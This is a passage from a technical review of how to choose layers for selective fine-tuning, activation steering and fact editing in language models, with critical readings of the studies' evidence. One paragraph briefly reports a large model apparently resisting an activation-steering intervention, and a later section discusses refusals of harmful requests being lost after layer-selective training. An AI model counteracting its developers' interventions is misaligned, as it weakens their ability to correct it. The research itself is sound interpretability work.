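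Salim and colleagues did not test reasoning, but they suggest the middle layers may matter more for it. Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*. They trained one LoRA adapter (the set of small added matrices) on mathematics problems in English and another on the same problems in a language such as Bengali. They then mixed the two sets of weights in steps of 10% and tested each mixture in Bengali.

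If accuracy stays level across the mixtures, the English training has already given the model roughly what the Bengali training would have. If accuracy dips, the size of the dip (the barrier) measures how poorly the two adapters combine. For example, if each adapter alone scores 60% and the worst mixture scores 50%, the barrier is 10 points. Accuracy stayed mostly level on reading tasks, but in mathematics it either dipped or rose steeply towards the target-language adapter.

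Lee and colleagues then trained only one third of the English adapter's layers on 500 problems in the target language. Training either the early or the middle third made the path level for most pairs of model and language. Training the final third helped least. This is consistent with the importance of rear layers for writing Javanese, because the mathematics test checks only the numerical answer, which the model can get right even when its Bengali is clumsy.

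Training the middle layers in English alone also helped. Training only the middle third on 500 more English problems reduced the average barrier from 10.2 to 8.4 points and raised accuracy from 46.8% to 47.8%. Training the early third on ordinary text in the target language reduced the barrier to 8.6 points but lowered accuracy to 45.6%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the middle layers do language-independent work that matters most for transferring mathematics. These differences are small, and they did not test whether the additional English problems would have helped just as much in other layers.

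The sample is also narrow. Of 27 model-language pairs, Lee and colleagues kept only the four in which training on the target language improved on the original model: Llama-3.1-8B in Bengali, and Qwen3-8B in Bengali, Swahili and Thai. In the other 23, training on 5,000 examples made the model worse at mathematics in the target language. For a capable model, whether to train at all may therefore matter more than which layers to train.

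## Choosing which layers to train for other tasks

A developer training a model to write Javanese can start from the rule that the outer layers matter most. There is no comparable rule for mathematics, logic, code or text editing, so researchers have looked for ways to calculate which layers to train. They usually score each layer before training, then train only the layers with the best scores. Different scoring methods often select different layers, and only some studies have compared the selected layers with randomly chosen ones.

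### Surgical fine-tuning

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested an early version of this idea on image classifiers in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*. They adapted trained classifiers to altered versions of their tasks, training one block of layers at a time. The best block depended on what had changed. It was the first block for corrupted images, a middle block for new subgroups of familiar classes (such as other kinds of vegetables), and the last layer for changed labels. When they reversed the numbering of ten image classes, training the best block gave 93.8% accuracy, compared with 85.9% for training the whole network. They attribute such gains to the small amount of new data, since training the whole network on so little can cause it to overfit and forget useful knowledge.

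They also added noise to the weights of one block at a time, so they knew which block was at fault. With noise in the first block, training that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for training everything and 33.7% for training only the last layer. With noise in the last layer, training the block below it worked as well (92.0%) as training the last layer itself (91.8%). Successful training at one layer therefore doesn't prove that the problem was there. Similarly, ROME's edits changed facts at layers where tracing had not located them.

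Trying every block takes one training run per block, so Lee and colleagues also tested scores that need only a single run. The best one scaled the learning rate of each part of the network by its relative gradient norm:

RGN = length of the gradient / length of the weights

For each weight, the gradient has one entry that measures how fast the model's error changes when that weight changes slightly. On average, this method ranked first among the six single-run methods compared, but it did worse than trying every block. On the reversed labels it reached 87.7%, about six points below the best block.

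### Scores for ranking layers

Gradient size is still a common score for choosing which layers of a language model to train. *Aletheia* (2026) applies LoRA to the half of the layers with the largest gradients and reports that training takes 15–28% less time.

Fisher information is closely related. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, calculate it for each layer from questions with known answers:

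Fisher score = average of (∂ log p(answer | question) / ∂ weight)²

The Fisher score averages the squared gradients over all the examples and all the weights in the layer. Suppose two layers have one weight each, and there are two examples. The gradients are 2 and −2 in layer A, and 1 and 1 in layer B. The average gradient is 0 in A and 1 in B, so B ranks first by gradient size. The Fisher score is 4 in A and 1 in B, so A ranks first by that measure. Layer A strongly affects both answers, but a change to its weight that improves one makes the other worse.

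Another score, the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output, takes less compute because it requires running the model but not calculating gradients. Men and colleagues used this similarity to find layers to delete, and Pang and colleagues use it to find layers to train, applying LoRA where it is below 0.85. If a layer's update is at right angles to the hidden state, it must be at least 62% as long as that state for the similarity to fall below 0.85.

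In four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the rank correlation between similarity and Fisher score was between −0.76 and −0.91, so layers that turn the hidden state further tended to have higher Fisher scores. Depth may explain part of this, because Fisher scores were generally high in the early layers, lower in deeper ones and higher again at the end, while similarity followed roughly the opposite pattern. Pang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a layer's Fisher score is at least A × (1 − similarity), where A differs between layers. Because A varies, the proof doesn't guarantee that a layer with lower similarity has a higher Fisher score.

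Other methods damage the model and measure the effect. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) set each layer's attention output and feed-forward output to zero in turn. They add the two resulting changes in the probability of the model's top token and train the layers with the largest totals. LIFT damages the model more mildly by storing some of the weights at low precision.

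### How LIFT chooses a block

Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) base LIFT, the method in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, directly on the three-stage account. LIFT divides a model into blocks with different proposed functions, tries to identify the block that limits performance on a task, and trains only that block. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct (32 layers) and Qwen2-7B-Instruct (28 layers), using three sets of logic problems (ProofWriter, FOLIO and LogicalDeduction) and GSM8K.

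The first step is to find where understanding ends. Shao and colleagues run the model on the same questions in two languages and compute the average cosine g(k) between the two hidden states at the last position after each layer k. They then calculate how the growth in similarity changes:

g(k+1) − 2g(k) + g(k−1)

For ProofWriter in English and Chinese, Llama-3's similarities start at 0.582, 0.640, 0.745 and 0.772. The formula gives +0.047 and then −0.078, so growth speeds up and then slows. LIFT places the boundary at this first sign change, which assigns layers 0 and 1 to understanding.

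Next, LIFT looks for a run of layers whose output has a cosine similarity above 0.94 with their input. It labels these layers "idle", the layers below them "active reasoning" and the layers above them text production. Llama-3 has 18–20 active reasoning layers, 8–10 idle ones and 2 for producing text, depending on the task. Qwen2 has 3 layers for understanding, 21–23 active reasoning layers, at most 2 idle ones and 2 for producing text.

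An understanding stage of two layers is very short. Zhao and colleagues settled on 6 and 8 layers for two other 32-layer models. In Llama-3, the similarity between languages also keeps rising after the boundary, reaching 0.851 about ten layers later. The rule detects where this convergence slows down, well before it ends.

The low-precision test comes next. Shao and colleagues round the weights of one block to 4-bit values, leave the others at 16 bits and measure accuracy on the first 1,000 training questions. They then do the reverse, keeping that block at 16 bits and rounding everything else. If a block is important, accuracy should be low in the first test and high in the second. When the two tests disagree, they choose the block with the largest difference between the two accuracies. For Llama-3 on GSM8K, the results were:

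| Block | Layers | Only this block at 4 bits | All other blocks at 4 bits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0–1 | 60.3% | 63.4% | 3.1 |
| Active reasoning | 2–21 | 59.0% | 60.9% | 2.0 |
| Idle | 22–29 | 62.0% | 62.2% | 0.2 |
| Text production | 30–31 | 61.4% | 63.3% | 1.9 |

Rounding the active reasoning layers did the most damage, but the first two layers had the largest difference, so LIFT chose those to train. In the other seven combinations of model and task, it chose the active reasoning layers. Finally, LIFT applies LoRA to the chosen block.

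### Results for Llama-3 and Qwen2

The table gives accuracy in percent, with the reported spread over four training runs.

| Model and task | Layers LIFT trained | Untrained | LoRA on all layers | LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, ProofWriter | 2–19 | 45.7 | 56.1 ± 2.0 | 57.7 ± 0.4 |
| Llama-3, FOLIO | 2–19 | 55.4 | 52.1 ± 1.7 | 58.2 ± 2.4 |
| Llama-3, LogicalDeduction | 2–21 | 46.3 | 53.3 ± 1.9 | 53.6 ± 2.5 |
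| Llama-3, GSM8K | 0–1 | 50.0 | 67.8 ± 0.6 | 74.0 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2, ProofWriter | 3–25 | 48.0 | 53.2 ± 3.1 | 53.5 ± 2.4 |
| Qwen2, FOLIO | 3–25 | 34.3 | 45.0 ± 0.7 | 44.7 ± 2.0 |
| Qwen2, LogicalDeduction | 3–23 | 50.3 | 53.8 ± 1.2 | 57.1 ± 3.3 |
| Qwen2, GSM8K | 3–25 | 78.9 | 74.5 ± 0.3 | 75.8 ± 0.2 |

LIFT clearly did better than LoRA applied to all layers when Llama-3 was tested on FOLIO and GSM8K. In most of the other cases, the difference was within the spread. Training with LIFT took 11.4% less time on average.

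Every trained version of Qwen2 scored below the untrained model on GSM8K, so LIFT's advantage is of little use there. Training only the first three layers gave 75.3%, about the same as training the 23 layers LIFT selected.

The blocks also differ greatly in size. Rounding 18 or 20 layers adds error in many more places than rounding two, so the largest block should usually do the most damage. Size also affects Shao and colleagues' training comparisons. The active reasoning block in Qwen2 covers up to 23 of 28 layers, and LoRA on 23 layers may do better than LoRA on two because it can learn more. They did not test a random block or a block of equal size elsewhere in the model. Size can't fully explain the rounding results, at least in Llama-3, where rounding the idle block did little harm even though it has 8–10 layers.

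The low-precision test is also noisy. On GSM8K, Llama-3 scored 63.4% with 30 of its 32 layers at 4 bits and 60.3% with only the other two at 4 bits. Rounding more layers should not raise the score, so the real effect is probably no larger than the random variation, which was up to 2.6 points. Llama-3's differences between blocks on ProofWriter are also mostly within the random variation. Its clearest result is on LogicalDeduction, where it scored 43.2% with the active block rounded and at least 47.5% with any other block rounded.

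On GSM8K, training 10.5 million parameters in the first two layers of Llama-3 worked better than training 167.8 million across all layers. It also worked far better than training the last two layers, which gave 56.5%. But Shao and colleagues also tried AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that decides during training where to put its parameters. With the same number of parameters as LIFT but access to every layer, AdaLoRA reached 72.4%. Most of the advantage over ordinary LoRA may therefore come from training fewer parameters, and only a small part from choosing the first two layers.

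### Translation and code

LIFT trains the layers that seem most sensitive. In *LLaMAX2*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) did nearly the opposite to improve translation in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. They trained each layer separately and found that training layer 20 made translation much worse. Gradients for the attention matrices were also largest around that layer. They therefore kept the middle layers fixed and trained the first 4 layers, then the last 15, which start just above layer 20.

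These numbers come from comparing different sets of layers. The scores below measure overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100 and are averaged over translation into and out of English.

| Layers trained | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1 |
| First 4 | 33.1 |
| First 15 | 22.9 |
| Last 4 | 29.9 |
| Last 15 | 32.7 |
| First 4 and last 4 | 34.3 |
| First 4 and last 15 | 35.4 |

Training layers at both ends of the model worked best, as it did when Salim and colleagues taught Llama-2 Javanese. Training only the first and last four layers gave about two-thirds of the gain. Training too many early layers did serious harm. Gao and colleagues did not include training 19 randomly chosen layers in this comparison, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain depends on the layers' position.

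Training the layers at one end of the model and then those at the other gave slightly better results than training both ends together, by 0.9 points for translation from English and 0.2 points for translation into English. Each stage used all the training data, so the extra training could explain the difference unless the joint run was twice as long.

For code generation, the choice of training data mattered much more than the choice of layers. Before this training, Qwen3-8B solved 55.7% of the problems in LiveCodeBench-V5, a programming benchmark. Gao and colleagues then trained it on Python examples from the OpenThoughts dataset, and it solved 24.0% when they trained all the weights and 25.2% when they trained only selected layers. When they used a dataset of synthetic web-programming tasks instead, it solved 53.3% with all the weights trained and 56.9% with only selected layers trained.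 Selecting layers therefore helped by 1 to 4 points with both datasets, but this was far too little to make up for the drop caused by training on the OpenThoughts examples.

### Text revision

Liu and Litman (2026), in *Intention-Adaptive LLM Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation*, train the layers with the largest gradients. In Qwen3-8B, these would include the layers that Gao and colleagues avoided. Their models first learn to recognise why a writer made a change, and then to revise text for a stated purpose, such as making it clearer or more fluent.

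In the first stage, the method makes a new choice of layers at every training step. It divides the layers into two groups so that gradient sizes vary as little as possible within each group, and trains the group with the larger gradients. For example, if four layers had gradient sizes of 9, 8, 2 and 1, it would train the first two. It then counts how often it chose each layer and uses these counts to select a fixed set for the second stage. Between 50% and 83% of the layers in that set had also been important for recognising the purpose of a change.

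Liu and Litman tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on three collections of revisions. Their method had a higher average score than LoRA on all layers in six of the nine combinations of model and collection, and it scored higher than training four random layers in all nine. For Llama-3.1-8B on single sentences, their method scored 61.4, compared with 61.1 for all layers and 58.0 for random layers. The random layers were at a disadvantage because their number was fixed at four and the model did not first learn to recognise why writers make changes. All the results come from single runs, so differences as small as 0.3 points mean little.

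### Where the methods disagree

These studies used different models and tasks, so their different choices of layers could all be good ones. But some of their reasons for choosing layers conflict. Liu and Litman treat a large gradient as a sign that a layer is useful for the task, whereas Gao and colleagues treat it as a warning. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to the weights, but training makes thousands of such changes. Even if the first few changes to a layer reduce the error quickly, later ones may do damage.

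The methods also differ in how they treat the layers between the middle and the end. LIFT and the similarity score both tend to leave them out because these layers barely change the direction of the hidden state. Gao and colleagues train most of them, since the last 15 layers of Qwen3-8B start at a relative depth of 0.58. The idle block in Llama-3 starts at 0.63 or 0.69. Translation may need these layers more than logic problems do, because the model has to write in many languages to translate but only has to give the letter of the right option to answer a logic problem.

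Studies agree more about the first few layers, though not completely. Zuo and colleagues ranked the 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B for four sets of instructions, and only layers 0, 1 and 2 were in the top seven every time. But LIFT leaves out the first two layers of Llama-3 for all three logic tasks, and training only those two on ProofWriter lowered accuracy from 45.7% to 37.3%.

Some of the differences between tasks may be due to chance. Zuo and colleagues found that the top-seven lists for two tasks shared, on average, 39.5% of the layers that appeared in either list, and they conclude that each task needs its own selection. But in larger models, repeating the ranking with 30 different inputs from the same source gave an overlap of only 65–75%, so a different ranking for a new task is only partial evidence that the task uses different layers.

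### Random layers as a control

If a score identifies useful layers, training those layers should work better than training the same number of random ones. Pang and colleagues tested this on mathematics. Training the low-similarity layers of Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA raised average accuracy from 32.6% to 52.2%, compared with 51.4% for random layers and 51.8% for all layers. Training random layers was nearly as good for learning the task, but training the selected layers better preserved common-sense reasoning.

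Zuo and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They trained a 36-layer model on Chinese instructions, varying how many layers they trained and how they chose them. The table shows perplexity, so lower is better.

| Number of layers | First layers | Last layers | Random | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.06 | 24.86 | 24.62 | 21.05 |
| 12 | 14.06 | 15.00 | 16.42 | 12.32 |
| 20 | 9.77 | 10.33 | 9.84 | 9.04 |
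| 28 | 6.55 | 8.04 | 7.30 | 6.97 |
| 32 | 6.03 | 7.08 | 6.30 | 6.32 |
| 36 (all) | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 |

The score was most useful for choosing 12 layers to train. Training the first four layers worked as well as training four chosen by the score, and with 28 or 32 layers, training the first ones worked better. Training every layer gave the lowest perplexity, so leaving layers out reduced the number of trained parameters but did not improve perplexity.

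None of the four ways of choosing layers spaced them evenly. Even spacing would be a useful control, because a set of high-scoring layers may do well partly by covering both the early and late parts of the model, which the first 12 or last 12 layers can't do. Random layers usually cover both parts, but a single random draw can leave large gaps.

On common-sense questions, in contrast, Zuo and colleagues found that training about 30% of the layers could work better than training all of them. The advantage was 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points in four models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. In larger models, averaged over three runs with 10,000 training examples, it was 1.2 to 1.6 points for Qwen-7B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, but only 0.2 points for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Size alone can't explain this difference, because Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B are about the same size.

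## Steering and editing at a chosen layer

Selective fine-tuning takes thousands of training steps to find a useful change within the chosen layers. Steering and weight editing are more direct, because the developer computes one vector or one matrix update in advance and applies it at a particular layer. The change often works best at a different layer from the one where the model seems to handle the behaviour or fact in question.

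### Building a steering vector and sweeping the layers

A widely used recipe comes from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). The experimenter collects pairs of texts that differ in one behaviour, such as a question followed by a flattering answer and the same question followed by an honest one. The vector for layer l is the average difference between their hidden states:

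v(l) = average of (h⁺(l) − h⁻(l))

While the model answers a new prompt, a program adds the vector with strength a:

h′(l) = h(l) + a · v(l)

Suppose the flattering texts give the states (3, 1) and (5, 3), and the honest ones give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 2), so their difference, v, is (3, 0). The second entry is the same for both texts in each pair, so it cancels. Adding v with a negative strength pushes the model towards honesty.

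Researchers usually choose l by trying every layer. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested every layer for seven behaviours in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj first steered each layer with strengths of 1 and −1, then tried nine strengths at the nine layers around the most responsive one. Raj kept the layer with the largest combined effect in both directions. The effects carried over well to new questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945. *TopoSteer* (2026) avoids these trials by scoring layers from the geometry of the stored states already used to compute the vectors.

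Hidden states grow longer with depth, so the same steering strength can change them by very different proportions at different layers. Raj therefore also reports the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the hidden state.

### Why the middle often works, and what goes wrong elsewhere

In *Interpretable LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* (2025), steering a model to refuse malicious instructions worked best at about layers 8–13 and less well on either side. A plausible reason is that by the middle layers the model has assembled words into meanings that a vector can shift, and enough layers remain to turn the shift into suitable wording. But "the middle" is a wide region, and the best layer within it varies. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) lists these best layers for its own type of steering vector:

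| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 21 | 16 | 15 |
| Sycophancy | 14 | 14 | 19 |
| Toxicity | 10 | 20 | 21 |
| Refusal | 20 | 10 | 8 |

A steering vector's effect may fade if the vector is added too early. *Stories in Space* attributes the fading of its single-layer steering to self-repair. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for Llama-3.3-70B, where steering at layer 33 of 80 gave clearer examples of the model resisting the intervention than steering at layer 50. Earlier steering leaves more layers that could correct the disturbance. But the experimenters chose layer 33 because it showed this behaviour, so the comparison is only suggestive.

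A vector added at a late layer has few layers left to act through, so it has to be stronger. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) steered individual sparse features at layer 36 of a 9-billion-parameter model, 86% of the way through its layers. For 46% of the features, even the greatest strength tested did not reach the target effect. Strong late steering can also damage the text. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), steering at layers 5 and 10 changed how the model approached a task, while steering at layers 15 and 20 tended to produce malformed output.

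Late steering can also fail because it changes positions that the model no longer uses. *Line of Sight* (2025) steered a vision-language model at the image-token positions, and the effect weakened with depth. The paper also tested setting the hidden states at those positions to zero. This was catastrophic in early layers, but the damage dropped steeply about halfway through the model, so the later layers apparently made little use of the image positions. The best layer to steer therefore depends on which positions the vector changes.

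The best layer to steer may also depend on the prompt. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (*Where to Steer*, 2026) measured how strongly 13 behaviours responded to steering in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Using the best layer for each prompt, instead of one fixed layer per behaviour, increased the response by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. The best layer was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. Some of this gain must be luck, because noise tends to inflate the highest of 32 or 40 measurements. But Gadgil and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the best layer from the prompt, and its choices consistently beat the fixed layer on prompts it had not seen, so part of the variation between prompts is real.

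### Choosing a layer for language control

Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Steering by Design*, propose a rule for choosing the layer before any steering takes place. They build one vector per language, the average state for that language minus the average for the others, and calculate the correlations between all the vectors at each layer. If the vectors largely share one direction, the layer scores high on what they call multilinguality:

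f = largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix / sum of all its eigenvalues

Separability is 1 − f, and the rule selects layers where it equals f. With 21 languages and the same correlation between every pair, the two are equal when that correlation is 0.475. The stated reason for the rule is that steering needs both structure the languages share, which keeps the text fluent, and a difference between languages that the vector can use.

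The rule selected layers 13–15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layers 14 and 23 in Gemma-2-9B. The Llama layers are close to where Qian and Scherrer's patching located the default to English and the arrival of content. Al Ghussin and colleagues then gave the models English sentences with instructions in one language to translate them, and steered the output towards another. They steered in the space of sparse autoencoders they had trained on 21 languages. The selected layers gave the best overall balance between writing in the intended language and translating well.

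When the vector and the instructions were for the same language, translation quality in Llama instead kept improving towards the last layers, while Gemma did better with earlier ones. So the best layer for overriding a prompt may differ from the best layer for reinforcing it.

The rule's success doesn't confirm the reasoning behind it. Separability is defined as one minus multilinguality, so the rule amounts to choosing layers where one number, multilinguality, equals 0.5. Al Ghussin and colleagues acknowledge that other statistics that change with depth might select the same layers, and two models are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

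*CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this kind of steering. It contains 70 open questions in each of 32 languages and tests whether steering can make a model answer them in each of the other languages. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language and the relevance of the answers. A model that always switches language but gives relevant answers only half the time scores 67%.

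On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mean-difference vectors averaged 84.5%, compared with 80.1% for switching language-specific neurons on and off, 67.7% for an instruction such as "Respond in German", and 48.6% for directions taken from probes. Probes could identify the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards, so a direction that identifies a language well can still be poor at making the model produce it.

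The comparison somewhat favours steering, because the experimenters chose its layer and strength from a sweep on the benchmark itself. The instruction also scored only 7.1% when the target was English, about what a model would get if it answered in English only when the question was in English, which may point to a problem with the prompts. Steering did much worse than instructions in several languages with less training text, such as Georgian (32.9% against 80.3%) and Maltese (15.6% against 68.7%). The model can evidently write these languages, but the vectors don't reliably make it do so.

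The layer sweep in *CLaS-Bench* complicates the preference for middle layers. In early layers, a steering strength of 1 was enough for scores above 80%, while around layer 20 a strength of 5 worked best. Strong vectors ruined the text when applied in early layers but not in late ones, which is the opposite of the pattern described above, where steering deep layers produced malformed output. *CLaS-Bench* suggests that late layers represent language in a more modular way. A simpler explanation is that all its vectors had the same length before scaling, so a given strength changed the hidden states proportionally less in late layers, where those states are longer. Language vectors were easiest to tell apart in layers 22–32, yet weak steering in much earlier layers was enough to switch the language.

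### Repairing answers that get lost on the way

Steering can also help when a model represents the right answer internally but doesn't write it. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B on facts such as the main religion of Thailand, in English and five other languages. The model answered only 21.3% of the questions correctly in the prompt's language. The logit lens showed that in 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer ranked first around layer 21 of 28, but the correct answer in the prompt's language never did. In the rest, the correct English answer didn't rank first either.

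Poor vocabulary does not fully explain the first group, because the model translated the same answers correctly 56.1% of the time when explicitly asked to. Lu and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state on factual questions from the average on translation requests and added the difference at the last position of layer 21. Among questions where the model had found the English answer, the share with a correct final answer rose from 39.6% to 67.7%.

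Even a perfect repair of this kind could correct the answers to only about 17% of all questions (21.7% of the 78.7% that went wrong). For the other errors, Lu and colleagues averaged the hidden states from prompts with five solved examples and added this average to the hidden states of prompts without examples. The problem was visible around layer 16, where the word for the relation, such as "religion", reached the last position less often than with English prompts, but the added vector worked best much earlier, at layer 3, with a strength of 2. The translation vector worked best at the layer where the problem it addressed appeared, but the search covered only layers 21–27, so it would have missed a better layer lower down.

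Together the two vectors raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average, and by up to 37.6 in the weakest language. They did better than a chain of prompts that translated the question into English, answered it and translated the answer back. Fine-tuning and putting five examples in the prompt were both more accurate overall, so the vectors are mainly useful when nobody can supply examples or pay for training. So far, these gains have appeared in only one small model.

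### Rewriting a fact with ROME and MEMIT

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing and ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They traced 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one hidden state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, feed-forward modules contributed much more than attention.

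Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers look up facts about the subject, add them to the residual stream, and leave it to attention in higher layers to copy the total to the last position. ROME treats the second feed-forward matrix W of one layer as a memory that returns a value for each key. An edit takes three steps:

1. Find the key k, the neuron activations at the last token of the subject, averaged over several contexts.
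2. Search for a value v that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty if it changes what the model takes the subject to be.
3. Change W so that k now returns v.

The change in the third step has an exact formula:

W′ = W + (v − Wk) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. W′ maps k exactly to v. If C is the identity matrix, a key at right angles to k returns the same value as before, while a key of the same length as k with a cosine of 0.5 to it receives half the change. Edits therefore tend to also affect subjects with similar keys, and C helps limit this.

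MEMIT extends the method to thousands of facts at once and spreads the update over several layers. According to *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026), researchers generally reuse a standard range of layers for each model.

A successful edit may also fail to carry over to closely related statements. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that ROME reliably makes a model produce the exact edited statement, such as "The capital of Canada is Rome", but does much worse when a test reverses the statement or replaces a word with a synonym.

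### Why a fact can be in one layer and editable in another

If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact. Hase and colleagues tested this in GPT-J by comparing tracing effects with edit success for individual facts rather than averages, and found almost no relation. They scored both measures as fractions of the largest possible effect. If restoring a few layers recovers half of the probability that "Seattle" lost when noise was added, the tracing effect is 0.5. If an edit raises the probability of a false answer from 0.02 to 0.90, its score is 0.88 out of a possible 0.98, or about 0.90.

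The two findings are compatible because tracing measures which states carry the existing fact, while an edit only has to outweigh them. Meng and colleagues argue that attention reads the sum of what many layers have written, so an edit can add to that sum at almost any of them. They had already conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact. Hase and colleagues make a similar point: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

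This account also explains why ROME did clearly worse only at the last layer. ROME changes the output at the subject's position, and after the last layer, no later attention layer can carry that change to the position where the model predicts the answer. The contrast between the last layer and the others is probably a large part of why the choice of layer predicted ROME's success so well.

ROME's results varied little across the remaining layers, so other experiments by Hase and colleagues are a better test of tracing. These experiments added MEMIT, two forms of fine-tuning, and new goals such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation in results on average. Much of the variation was left to explain, but adding tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was still only weakly informative in its best case,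 which was training the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject. That task closely imitates tracing and has little practical use. All these tests used short English statements and models with at most 6 billion parameters.

### When localisation did help

Tracing can still help choose one layer for a whole model, even if it fails for individual facts. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-3-12B at every layer. Using a single fixed layer for each model and dataset usually worked almost as well as using the best layer for each fact. In GPT-2 XL, the fixed layer scored 98.7% on one dataset, compared with 100% for the best layer for each fact, but on another it scored 82.6%, compared with 89.0%. Good layers overlapped across datasets but differed between models, which fits Hase and colleagues' finding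 that the layer matters much more than the fact.

Trying every layer takes a lot of compute, so Datta and colleagues estimate the best one to edit from gradients. For each fact in a small sample, they calculate the gradients for the old and new answers, multiply them entry by entry, and add up the products for each layer. Editing the layer with the highest total usually worked better than editing the one chosen by tracing, which worked better than editing a random layer. On one dataset, the overall score was 8.7% higher with their method than with random layers.

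Studies of models that process sound or images offer further support, with a similar limit. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits were better and more specific at layers and word positions with higher tracing effects. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing layers chosen by tracing in Gemma 3 scored 75.0 on a fine-grained test of generalisation, compared with 70.9 for the last three layers and 76.3 for layers chosen for each input. But the last layers are a weak baseline, and all three choices scored between 94.8 and 96.0 on the basic test of whether the edit worked.

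The clearest benefit came from looking for the layers that first supply a fact, as Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) did in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They confirmed that tracing effects on the output is a poor guide to where to edit, and that edits guided by it often work no better than training the whole model. They suspected that such tracing favours the components that extract a fact and turn it into an answer. Editing those components can block one route to the fact but leave it available through other routes.

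Researchers trained probes on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to detect which sport an athlete plays. They selected the feed-forward parts of the layers where probe accuracy rose sharply, rather than the layer with the highest accuracy, which might only pass on information added by lower layers. They then fine-tuned the selected parts to make the model give a false sport for 16 or 64 athletes. As controls, they trained components chosen by tracing, random components and the whole model. The number of trained parameters was the same in every case except the whole model.

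The difference appeared when Guo and colleagues switched to multiple-choice questions, on which models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the original knowledge came back after edits guided by tracing, but only about 20% after edits in the lookup layers. Probes could still recover the old answers almost perfectly from the early layers of models whose edits were guided by tracing, which supports the explanation that these edits left the source of the fact intact.

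These results don't contradict Hase and colleagues, who tested whether the model completed the edited sentence or a paraphrase with the new fact, but did not try to recover the old one. Locating the fact helped when the method identified where the model produces the fact rather than where the fact affects the output, and when the edit had to withstand new question formats or retraining. But location made little difference when Guo and colleagues changed every basketball player's sport to golf, perhaps because the model could learn one general substitution instead of a new fact about each athlete.

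## What else changes when only some layers are changed

After editing a fact or training a few layers, a developer can easily test whether the intended change worked. Whether the change was safe is a separate matter, and "safe" can mean three things:

- The model keeps its other abilities. Researchers run benchmarks on unrelated tasks before and after the change, and call any loss forgetting.
- The model keeps its trained safeguards, above all its refusals of harmful requests. The usual measures are the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless requests it wrongly refuses (over-refusal).
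- The model shows no unforeseen behaviour. To test this, researchers ask open questions unrelated to the training, and people or another model score the answers. This is the hardest to test, because nobody knows in advance what to look for.

A model can stop refusing harmful requests without becoming equally harmful, so refusals and unsafe answers need to be measured separately. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, searched answers to harmful requests for typical refusal phrases and also rated them with Llama-Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers. In 92% of these cases, the answer contained no refusal phrase but Llama-Guard rated it safe.

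### Forgetting after layer-selective training

Pang and colleagues trained each layer of Llama-3.2-1B separately on mathematics problems. Training some layers improved mathematics more, while training others did more damage to common-sense reasoning. Because the damage did not match the benefit in every layer, choosing which layers to train could improve the balance between them.

The selection rule picks layers whose input and output have low similarity. It needs only the last token of each of 100 training questions, and computing the scores took 2.8 seconds for Llama-3.2-3B. Because the rule is based only on data from the new task, better retention of other tasks is a by-product that has to be measured.

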